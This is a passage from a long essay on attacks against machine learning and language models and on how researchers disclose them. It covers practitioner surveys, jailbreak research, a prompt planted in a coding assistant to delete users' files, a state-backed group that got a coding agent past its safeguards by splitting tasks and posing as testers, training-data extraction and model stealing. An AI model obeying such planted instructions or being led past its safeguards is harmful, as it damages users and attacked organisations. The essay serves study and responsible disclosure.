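Several teams asked people who build or protect machine learning systems what they thought of these attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. One analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Only six of the organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten organisations said poisoning would hurt them most, six said model theft, and only two said adversarial examples, the attacks researchers had concentrated on.

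Practitioners did not necessarily know better than researchers what attackers do. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning worried people because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to produce racist messages in 2016. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of the field. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), which is based on 15 interviews at European start-ups, found that most participants did not understand the subject well enough to secure a system in use.

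Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but the researchers classed only five replies as attacks on machine learning, and they could not always tell an attack from an ordinary failure. Two of the five concerned image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The most detailed case involved workers at a partner company who labelled training data and stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would replace them.

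The practitioners who dismissed an attack often had specific reasons. Fourteen said no outsider could reach their training data, and eight doubted anyone would bother to poison it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) also suggests that practitioners may have shown little concern because their companies gave outsiders so little access to their models. But Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning worried about them more. Some of the indifference was probably sound judgement and some ignorance, and we can't tell from a survey of opinions how much was which. The sample may even have overstated concern, because the researchers recruited partly through online groups for machine learning practitioners, including one devoted to a tool for testing robustness.

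A company that took the threat seriously might still decide not to harden its models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when hardening is worth its cost in accuracy. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that every attack succeeds. A robust model resists the attacks but is less accurate by z. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

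z = A × p.

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and is attacked in 1 per cent of cases, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it has to be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. Robust models usually lose more than that, and training them can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should leave their models alone and reduce the risk in other ways, such as changing the system around the model.

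The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes are equally harmful. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, then by the same equation the robust model can lose nearly nine points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a fraudulent loan can cost far more than an honest error, because the thief may move the money abroad. The value of p would also have to come from an observed threat model, which few companies seem able to provide.

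### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers usually reply that they are studying the worst case rather than measuring current crime. Defences that depend on secrecy may fail when the secret gets out, so researchers assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence. A defence that survives this attacker should also survive attackers who know less. Worst-case attacks can also reveal a weakness before criminals find it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They regard each of the 88 papers as legitimate and object only to what the papers collectively leave out.

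In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked on Twitter why his team should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that his group had wanted to show that one malware detector design, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, was much less secure than others. The group had never tried to defeat a whole antivirus product. A company would benefit from knowing about the weakness before it adopts the design, even if no criminal has yet exploited it.

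But the experiment on handwritten digits exposed a weakness in the worst-case argument. The worst attack a paper's rules allow can still be milder than what a real attacker would do, since the attacker doesn't have to follow those rules. In that case, a good score is weak evidence of safety in use.

Tests of language models have a similar problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested a range of AI systems with a fixed set of known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, though for some systems it barely changed or fell. The benchmark's makers expect that developers will increasingly train systems to refuse anything that resembles a known jailbreak. A system could then do well on the test by recognising old attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

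### What language models changed

Chatbots removed several obstacles that had kept attackers from using published attacks. In 2022, many commercial models were built into larger systems, where outsiders could not query them directly. Now anyone can query a leading model for the price of a subscription and attack it in ordinary language. Assistants that read web pages and email also process text from strangers, so an attacker may not need an account.

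Real attacks followed in 2025. In July someone inserted a prompt into a public release of Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant, instructing it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the prompt from running and that no customer's resources were harmed. In November Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company that was testing defences.

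Both cases fit what Apruzzese and colleagues had found in phishing, because the attackers used plain words and no gradients. But many jailbreak researchers also study attacks written in plain words, so the methods of researchers and attackers are now much closer than they were for images. We can't estimate how common such attacks are from two publicised cases. Companies decide what to disclose, and a victim may never learn that an assistant followed a stranger's instructions.

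Experiments have been slower to move into the real world. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys work on the security of programs that search the web for a user and write up what they find. Of the studies it covers, 55.9 per cent used simulated or offline material and 32.4 per cent used the real web. None planted false material and followed it through a commercial deep research product to the final report, so nobody has shown how well such an attack would work against the products people use. Researchers have good reason to avoid such a test, since false pages on the real web could mislead real people.

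Claims of danger can also go beyond the evidence. In 2026 a reported jailbreak led to export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to an account by the security expert Kate Moussouris, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, researchers had given the model code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Willison calls it absurd to treat this as a jailbreak, because fixing bugs is what coding models are for. A script that tests a repair can also help someone attack a system that lacks it, so the output wasn't necessarily harmless. But the researchers already knew about the flaws and did much of the work themselves, so on this account the experiment gives little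 idea of how much the model would help an attacker who didn't know the flaws and couldn't do that work.

### Are more jailbreak papers worth writing?

Even if jailbreaks matter in practice, another paper about them may not add much. Rando (2025) argues this in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post for ICLR, a large machine learning conference. He compares jailbreak research to work on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which teams competed for slightly higher scores. The early jailbreak papers showed that safeguards fail when users rephrase their requests, and that software could find working phrasings automatically. He thinks too many later papers make a small change to a known method and report a success rate a few percentage points higher. He points out that researchers testing a model's robustness still use one of the original automatic attacks rather than its slightly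 improved successors.

The small improvements may not be real. According to *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a jailbreak usually has many variants, and the success rate of one doesn't show how the others perform. The paper also cites earlier findings that the rate depends on settings such as the attacker's budget, and that unreliable judging of the answers can inflate it. A gain of five points could come from a lucky choice of variant or a lenient judge.

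Rando would still welcome a paper that breaks a defence its makers claim is robust, uncovers a new kind of weakness, or examines a new kind of product, such as an agent. He sees little value in another fictional scenario that coaxes a model into answering, or in a small change that gets round the latest patch, since everyone knows such patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

He also reports colleagues' objections. Some argued that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people would achieve more on less crowded problems. Others said that AI systems are becoming harder to break. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the improvement to companies adding components around their models and keeping the details secret. That protects users for now, but makes it harder for outsiders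 to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem. Rando and his co-authors are gloomier in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025). They argue that the problems researchers now study are less clearly defined than the earlier ones involving images, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, so another decade of work might produce little progress.

Rando seems right about what makes a good paper, and few readers will learn much from another jailbreak built on a role-playing story. But a jailbreak that teaches researchers nothing can still help a criminal. The group that Anthropic caught relied on a false claim to be doing security work, the kind of familiar pretext that Rando tells authors to stop writing about. He notes that academics did not publish hundreds of papers on slightly different buffer overflows after the first famous account of how to exploit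 one. But vendors still needed to hear about each overflow in their own products, and chatbot developers may likewise need to hear when an old trick works on a new chatbot.

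## What happened when researchers warned the vendors?

A company that hears of an attack on its product might remove the weakness, block the published attack while leaving the weakness in place, refuse to act, or not reply. Several research teams have published accounts of how companies responded, some with exact dates.

Published cases over-represent successful disclosures. Researchers have more reason to describe a warning that led to a fix than one that a company ignored. Bounty programmes also typically limit what researchers can tell others while the company works on a fix, so a long-running case may never become public. Researchers also write most accounts at the time of publication, before anyone can know how long a fix will last.

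### One trick, two industries

Nicholas Boucher's research at the University of Cambridge comes closest to a controlled comparison. On 18 June 2021, he and three colleagues first posted *Bad Characters*, which shows how to fool language software with text that looks normal. Computers store text as a series of numbered characters. Some are invisible, some look identical to others, and some reverse the direction of the text on screen, which helps when a document mixes Arabic and English. A program can therefore receive quite different text from what a person sees. The team used such text to make translation systems mistranslate and to get abusive posts past filters.

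Eight days later the researchers thought of using the trick on source code. A reviewer would see harmless code on the screen, while the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, would read something else. Many products share the same open-source components, so one hidden flaw could spread widely. *Trojan Source*, the paper on this second attack, demonstrates it in 12 programming languages.

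*Talking Trojan* (2022) follows the disclosure from discovery to public release, and Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, compares it with what happened to the language attack. Between 25 July and 4 August 2021, the team sent a two-page summary with suggested defences to 13 companies and open-source projects, and it eventually contacted 19 in total. On 9 September it asked for help from CERT/CC, which took the case the same day and gave the vendors a shared message board. The team published on 1 November, 99 days after the first report. By then, all 19 recipients had confirmed receipt and nine had committed to a patch.

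Several vendors refused at first. Some companies pay an outside platform to sort incoming reports, and these platforms often replied within hours but closed many reports as harmless. They recognised familiar flaws such as buffer overflows but were bad at judging a new one. The researchers usually got further when they asked for a full-time employee of the company to look at the report. When companies that handled their own reports stalled, the team wrote to people it already knew there. Five of the 11 recipients with bounty programmes eventually paid, between $525 and $5,000 each, and two of those five had first declined. A vendor's first refusal is therefore weak evidence of what it would decide after proper thought, but a researcher with no contacts might never get past it.

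The patches were mostly warnings. GitHub, a code-sharing site, now displays a banner above suspicious files, and the compilers for Rust and C gained similar alerts. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug", arguing that the attack deceives human reviewers and that the Java team does not make tools for reviewing code. The team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, also refused, but had a better reason. Node.js does not compile code in advance, so a false alarm would appear while a program was running and could do more damage. Either the language or the editor could block the attack, so the developers of each could leave the work to the other.

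The companies behind the language systems did much less. More than two years after the team warned them, Boucher found virtually no changes except at Google Translate, which seemed to have become resistant to invisible and look-alike characters, though reversed text could still fool it. He suggests several explanations. Retraining a large model takes time and money. Data scientists, unlike people who build operating systems, are not used to shipping urgent patches. The press paid far more attention to the source-code attack, and security staff and language specialists in the same company may each expect the other group to deal with the problem.

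The cost of retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the team's suggested defences, cleaning up the text before it reached the model, required no retraining. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the researchers reported the two attacks differently. For the source-code attack they used official channels, set a deadline, brought in CERT/CC and launched a website. For the language attack they only wrote to contacts at the companies, because they doubted that bounty programmes would accept a flaw in a machine learning system. Weaker pressure could easily explain a slow start, but it explains less convincingly why companies did nothing for two years about an attack that anybody could read about. I therefore think the difference between the industries was probably real, though smaller than it looks.

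Even with only 13 recipients, answering questions became a full-time job for several weeks, which supports the point by Lent and colleagues that warning dozens of companies takes effort that authors seldom mention. Two recipients tried out the technique in public before the agreed date. A conference then rejected the paper, and its reviewers gave the publicity, which had revealed the authors' names, as one reason. Companies typically pay no bounty for a flaw reported through CERT/CC, so a researcher who wants the money does better to approach the paying companies one at a time and leave the others uninformed. This matters for AI because one attack often works on several companies' models.

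### Training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that a repetitive request made ChatGPT behave strangely. His team did not understand what it had found until 31 July, when it compared the output with a public collection of text and found long matching passages, which showed that ChatGPT was reproducing its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200. Some of the output contained real people's contact details.

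The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. It also sent drafts to the makers of the open models in the study. The odd behaviour was already partly public, because other people had posted about it in early August without realising where the text came from.

By the time the paper appeared, the attack no longer worked in its simplest form. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused an attempt to repeat it. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that accompanied the paper, argues that blocking an exploit does not fix the vulnerability behind it. A company can block the exploit, in this case the repetitive request, with a simple filter. But the model would still have memorised part of its training data, an unusual input could still make it stop behaving like a chatbot,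 and other exploits might look nothing like the first.

Less than two months later, security staff at Dropbox, a file storage company that uses OpenAI's models in its products, had found a way round the filter. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how they varied the request slightly and got memorised text out of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication, but its filter was blocking the new version by 29 January, and OpenAI let Dropbox publish on 19 March.

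Dropbox also reported that a very short request could keep a model busy for more than ten minutes, which an attacker might use to overload the service. OpenAI added a time limit but did not confirm that this was a bug. Someone who counted only the flaws that vendors acknowledge would record this report as a failure, even though OpenAI changed its product.

The filters did not solve the problem. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version of the work, presents two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models. It concludes that existing safeguards against such leaks are limited.

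### A secret in the interface

Vendors responded most fully when researchers took something that belonged to the vendors themselves. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) copied the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

A language model finishes its work by turning an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of the l words, or pieces of words, that could come next:

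scores = W × g.

Here g is the internal list and W is the final layer, a table with l rows and h columns. In a large model l might be 100,000, while h is only a few thousand. Each set of scores therefore depends on far fewer numbers than it contains, and an outsider who collects enough sets can work out h. With more analysis, the outsider can also recover W, except for some ambiguity that the scores cannot resolve. The value of h roughly indicates a model's size, which OpenAI had kept secret. For GPT-3.5 the team extracted only h, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

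The researchers told every service they knew was vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They got OpenAI's approval before copying the layers, checked the results with the company and deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack relied on features that let developers see and adjust the model's probabilities, so the companies could restrict those features without changing the models.

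The conditions for this disclosure were unusually good. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, so some of them were in effect reporting a flaw to their own employers. Few outsiders could expect a company to let them steal part of its model.

### Weaknesses that many models share

Other warnings concerned behaviour that no single company could remove by changing an interface. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an automatic method for finding strings of text that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Before publishing, the researchers warned the organisations hosting the large closed models in the study. They expected the printed examples to stop working, but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying problem. They published the method in full, arguing that any determined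 team would have discovered it and that handmade jailbreaks were already widely available.

Their ethics statement does not mention any replies, so the outcome is unknown. The warning gave companies a chance to block the strings in the paper, but that does little to stop someone who uses the method to generate more.

A vendor can also accept a report and pay for it without outsiders learning whether it fixed the problem. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes an attack on fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a company's model further on their own data. The attack used harmless-looking training data to undo a model's safeguards. The researchers told OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. On 21 February OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and paid a bounty. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed they understood the problem and gave permission to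 publish, but the paper's disclosure statement doesn't mention a fix by either company.

Project Zero sets a date and publishes whether or not the vendor agrees, and the Cambridge team and Nasr's team also worked to fixed dates. In the fine-tuning case, as with Dropbox, the vendor had a say in when the researchers could publish. Giving vendors that say is friendlier, but it removes the pressure that made deadlines effective in ordinary software.

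A case involving GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, had a clearer result. Such assistants automatically add code from around a project to the requests they send to a language model. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone with permission to contribute to a shared project could exploit this by renaming a variable. The program still worked as before, but Copilot began to suggest code that would let an attacker send commands to the project's database. A human reviewer would have little reason to object to the new name.

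The researchers reported an attack on Copilot to GitHub, and their later tests suggested that this particular attack had stopped working. The tests could not show whether GitHub had repaired the flaw or had changed the model, or the way Copilot collects code, for some other reason.

The wider weakness remained. On a test of secure coding with eight models, the same technique turned an average of 52 per cent of correct answers into working but vulnerable code, although a successful search typically took thousands of queries. Training models on examples of the attack did not make them safe. The team found that all seven coding assistants it examined collected code automatically, but its ethics statement mentions a report only to GitHub.

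Researchers also sometimes receive little more than thanks for their reports, as the team behind the 2026 cipher attack did. They cannot tell from such a reply whether anyone who could change the model has read the report.

### Telling colleagues

Researchers sometimes give advance warning even when there is no product to protect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen academic defences, and the researchers warned the inventors in advance. They offered to share their code or the altered inputs so that the inventors could check the results. All the inventors confirmed the results except one team, which never answered.

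The inventors had less to lose than any company in the other cases because they had no customers to protect and nothing to patch, although they did have to accept that their published claims were wrong. The warning mainly served to catch any mistakes by the attackers before publication. Once the inventors agreed with the results, there was little reason to withhold anything, and the attackers released all their code.

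### What predicts a fix?

The outcomes do not divide neatly into fixed, partly mitigated, declined and unanswered, partly because one report can have several recipients.

| Source | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Trojan Source* | Nine of 19 recipients committed to patches; Oracle and Node.js refused | Partly mitigated; declined by some |
| *Bad Characters* | Google improved Translate; others changed almost nothing | Partly mitigated at one company |
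| Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT began refusing the request | Partly mitigated |
| Breitenbach and Wood | OpenAI widened its filter and added a time limit | Partly mitigated |
| Carlini and colleagues | OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces | Closest to fixed |
| *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* | No replies recorded | Unknown |
| *No, of Course I Can!* | OpenAI paid a bounty; OpenAI and Anthropic allowed publication | Accepted, no repair recorded |
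| Štorek and colleagues | The attack on Copilot stopped working | Partly mitigated |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | Twelve of 13 teams confirmed the results | Nothing to patch; one unanswered |

In this small group, the best predictor of a quick response is whether the company can make a narrow change outside the model. OpenAI could widen a filter within five days, and it could restrict what its interface revealed without retraining. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) reports that an eavesdropper could learn the length of each piece of text in an assistant's encrypted replies, and that many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had this leak before the disclosure. The leak should be similarly easy to close, because a vendor can disguise the lengths without changing the model.

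Even when a fix is easy, someone inside the company has to regard the problem as theirs. The companies warned about the language attack could have cleaned up their input text, but almost none of them seem to have done so.

Vendors may be more likely to fix a problem that threatens their own money or secrets. Both kinds of extraction exposed information that OpenAI wanted to keep private, whereas the victims of a mistranslation or a hidden insult are mostly other people. But the extraction attacks could also be stopped by a filter or an interface change, so it is impossible to tell from these cases which factor mattered more. The Copilot attack threatened developers and their users more than GitHub, and it still stopped working after the report.

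When many models share a weakness, a vendor is more likely to block one attack than to do nothing. Every model that Nasr's team had studied memorised some of its training data, and OpenAI still acted against the particular request that revealed it. Shared weaknesses are hard to handle in ordinary software too, as in the argument between the maintainers of programming languages and those of editors. But a compiler's maintainers could add a warning for the whole family of tricks, while nobody knew how to prevent all memorisation in a language model or make it resist every manipulative string.

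The researchers' connections to the vendors probably also affected the responses. The people who got the fastest or fullest responses included employees of the companies concerned and a business customer, and the Cambridge team often relied on personal contacts. Nine accounts are too few to separate the effect of these connections from that of the reports' quality. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), the Cambridge researchers hoped that others would publish the details of individual disclosures. Accounts from people who had no contacts and whose reports had no effect would be the most useful.

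## Should attack code be published, and what do conferences require?

Researchers who have warned a vendor and agreed on a disclosure date still have to decide whether to publish the attack code. An expert can often rebuild an attack from a good description, given time. Publishing the code also makes the attack available to less skilled people, who may be unable to work from the description but can download and run a program.

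Publishing attack code lets other researchers check that an attack works as reported, and it gives people who design defences a strong attack to test against. It also saves time for a company's security staff, who may have only an afternoon to work on a problem that took the attack's inventors months. But it makes the attack easier for criminals too. With ordinary software, researchers can reduce this risk by waiting for a patch before they publish the code, but many weaknesses in models have no patch.

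A program that uses a language model to break into computers can also become a stronger attacker after it is published, because anyone with a copy can later connect it to a stronger model with hardly any more work. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers and found that only two acknowledged this.

### Checking each other's work

DeepSec was a platform for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its makers rewrote many published methods to fit it, presented the results in 2019 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), and released their code. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, reported serious errors. DeepSec's results gave one simple attack a 30.4 per cent success rate against a model that recognises handwritten digits. Carlini's own version of the attack succeeded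 66 per cent of the time against the same model. He also ran DeepSec's version 16 times and found a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points in its success rate, large enough that many of the reported differences between attacks could have been due to chance. DeepSec had also tested defences with attacks built for undefended models, which makes a defence look better than it is.

Readers could spot some errors without the code. In one table, an attacker allowed to make large changes to an image succeeded less often than one allowed only small changes, even though the first attacker could have made the same small changes. Elsewhere, the permitted changes were large enough to turn any image solid grey. But a reader with only the paper would have struggled to tell how far the simple attack fell short.

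Apruzzese and colleagues use this episode to argue for a "just culture", in which people expect mistakes, look for their causes and learn from them instead of punishing whoever made them. Only about half of the 88 papers they read had released code. They suspect that fear of criticism is part of the reason, though they did not ask the authors. What happened to DeepSec could easily add to that fear. Carlini told readers to disregard most of the results in three tables and wrote that badly run experiments published as authoritative are worse than none. DeepSec's developers might have avoided this criticism if they had not released their code. Apruzzese and colleagues praise them for releasing it and are glad that the paper stayed in the conference proceedings. A just culture would still need corrections as blunt as Carlini's, because a major reason to publish code is to let others find errors.

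Apruzzese and colleagues accept two main reasons for withholding material. It may contain private user data, or an employer may not want to show attackers how its own system works. Authors in that position should describe their models in enough detail for others to rebuild them, and test on public data where they can. Apruzzese and colleagues think researchers without such constraints must supply the technical material. Neither reason applies to an academic who worries that criminals will use the attack on somebody else's product.

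### GPT-2 and the comparison with software

AI researchers argued at length about that worry in 2019, over a language model rather than an attack. In February, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. It feared that people would mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. The company released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security.

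Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. The team published the code, gave the larger version to researchers who asked by email, and released that version publicly several months later. It argued that criminals could easily build their own model, that defenders need to understand an attack, and that secrecy is poor protection. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and gave the danger as a reason for openness.

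Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that it was futile for OpenAI to hold the model back. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month, while OpenAI's had lasted several months.

The comparison with software fails because a software company can use the month's delay to write a patch, but no patch can stop people from believing fake articles. Some researchers proposed warning the public. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true reports as well. Detection software helps only partly. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger could therefore use a freely available detector to choose which articles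 to publish.

### Who gains from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest questions for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The first is what attackers would know without it. Publication does little extra harm if criminals would soon have discovered the same thing or already share it among themselves. The next is who could use it. The most skilled attackers don't need the paper and the least skilled can't follow it, so it matters most to people in between, who could apply the idea but would not have thought of it. Publishing code extends this group to less skilled people, and publishing trained weights extends it to people who could not have paid for the training.

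How publishing an attack affects defenders depends largely on whether a fix exists and how easily it reaches everyone who needs it. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and may install itself. Flaws in mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in his own field, computer security.

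Shevlane and Dafoe mostly considered people who use AI to harm others, such as the criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Attacks on models are more like ordinary software flaws, because somebody could usually change the affected product, though how much that would help varies greatly between attacks.

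The leak that let Carlini, Paleka and colleagues copy the final layer of two OpenAI models is an easy case, because it makes sense to wait for the fix and then publish the attack code. A rival company with good mathematicians might well have found the leak on its own. OpenAI and Google could change their interfaces centrally, so every user got the new version at once. After that, the code could do much less damage to those two services, and other companies could use it to check their own.

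Strings of text that make many chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse are a harder case. The researchers who published the method argued that any determined team would have discovered it. That may be true of a government agency, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power. Someone who could not have devised the method can use a program to generate new strings after vendors block the published ones. Nobody knows how to remove the weakness, and the publishers of open models cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

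Published attack code has also helped defenders. Rando reports that researchers still test models with one of the early automatic attacks, so at least one such program has been useful for years. The case for publishing a fiftieth is much weaker, because by then the weakness is well known and testers have decent tools, but attackers get another method that vendors may not have learned to block.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing a fiftieth similar attack program makes little difference, since every author could say the same. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to write a conference's rules, but an author who withholds code while 49 similar programs stay online probably protects very few people.

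### Between full release and none

Authors can also release part of their material, or release it only to some people, but few explain such a choice. Of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito audited, 21 published their code, 23 did not mention whether it was available, and only four withheld it or restricted access for stated security reasons.

In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) show that a malicious program can mislead language models that screen files for malware. They withheld the attack code, the malware samples and any tool that would produce ready-made attacks. They also ran their experiments in an isolated environment and did not submit active malicious files to online scanning services. Withholding the tool stops people who cannot write their own, but it does much less to stop an experienced malware author who reads the paper.

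The researchers published a partial defence alongside the attack, an instruction telling the model to treat a file's claims about itself as unverified. In a test on 35 malicious files, the number that passed as harmless fell from 29 to 15. Companies can use the instruction immediately, and the test result shows them that they will need a better defence.

In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) evaluated 40 known attacks on language models in one framework. They worried that collecting methods from many papers and code repositories would make harmful attacks easier to reproduce. They therefore published records of sources and versions, derived measurements, harmless examples and the analysis code, but restricted access to the harmful requests and answers, the working poisoned records and the altered models.

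Outsiders can use the public part to rebuild the paper's tables, but they might miss errors in attacks they cannot run, and some of DeepSec's worst errors were in its attacks. To check for such errors, someone independent would also need access to the controlled material. In their statements on ethics and open science, Guo and colleagues do not explain who can get it.

Delaying the code's release is the option software researchers know best, but it only helps if someone uses the time to address the weakness. OpenAI took five days to widen its filter after Dropbox's report, so a 90-day delay is plenty for a change of that size. When a weakness has no known fix, the code may be about as dangerous after 90 days as it was at the start.

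Happe and Cito found no sign that authors who hold material back are more careful in other ways. Of the 27 papers that released code or attack prompts, 11 offered some countermeasure, even if only general advice to defenders, compared with seven of the 27 that released neither. These numbers are small, and most papers in the second group gave no reason for not releasing their code, so some authors may never have got round to publishing it.

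### Glaze and the artists who use it

Image generators can learn to imitate an artist's style from a handful of pictures, and many artists fear losing customers to the imitations. *Glaze* (2023) describes a University of Chicago tool that makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The changes are meant to make a model trained on the picture learn a different style. Glaze is therefore an attack that protects people, the kind that Albert and colleagues looked for and hardly ever found. By June 2023 artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. Its developers repeatedly told them on the website, on Twitter and by email that it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it.

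Attacks soon followed. Glaze's developers tested one, IMPRESS, using its inventors' code and reported several limitations (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*). Six months later, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, concluded that the main idea behind IMPRESS was sound. They tested Glaze and two similar tools against stronger methods, most of which used ordinary image-processing software. They trained an image generator on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, and paid online raters compared its output with imitations based on unprotected art. The researchers found that all three protections were easy to bypass, and that the best imitations were as good as those made from unprotected pictures.

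In tests by Hönig and colleagues, Glaze performed worse than its developers had reported, even before anyone tried to defeat it. Hönig and colleagues had used a different standard training script, and they discovered that this was the reason only after the developers gave them the original script to compare.

Hönig and colleagues used raters who were not artists, because most artists they approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' limits. They argue that lay people's opinions matter too, because lay people might buy the imitations. That seems fair for judging the threat to an artist's income, though an artist might notice differences in style that a customer would miss.

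The researchers told the developers of all three tools before publishing. In a reply on their website, the Glaze developers thanked them and announced version 2.1, which added some protection against the new attack. The Glaze developers had first tested their own version of the attack. The researchers then sent the original code, which produced better pictures and showed that those tests had understated the attack's strength. DeepSec's makers had made a similar mistake when they rewrote other people's attacks. Defenders evidently benefit from having the original code, but in this case a private copy was enough.

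The two teams still disagreed about whether such tools are worth having. The developers understood the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none. They replied that antivirus programs and spam filters are valuable even though attackers sometimes get past them, and that artists would update their tools and treat their pictures again. They add elsewhere on the Glaze website that laws may take years to catch up, perhaps too long for artists. Hönig and colleagues put their conclusion less strongly than the developers did, warning that such tools give a false sense of security and cannot reliably protect artists, and calling for alternatives.

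One important weakness of the comparison with antivirus software is that an update to Glaze does nothing for a picture that a forger has already downloaded, whereas an antivirus update protects the computer from then on. The forger can keep the picture until somebody invents a better attack. Hönig and colleagues consider this disadvantage inherent, because the artist always has to act first. Glaze may still deter forgers who won't take the extra trouble, and Glaze's developers found that the attack often damaged textured pictures and faces. Glaze's value therefore depends on how determined forgers are, which the study did not measure.

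Artists who rely on a broken protection need to know about it more than they need a repaired version, because the repair cannot help the pictures they have already posted. Under ordinary disclosure, researchers and developers first talk privately, while artists go on posting work under a protection that both groups know is weak. A short delay is reasonable if it produces a better version for new pictures, but a long one would be hard to defend. Secrecy would also have protected few people in this case, because Hönig and colleagues think even low-skilled forgers could have beaten the tools from the start. Artists also need to hear, in language they can understand, which tools failed and on what kinds of picture, but they have little use for attack code.

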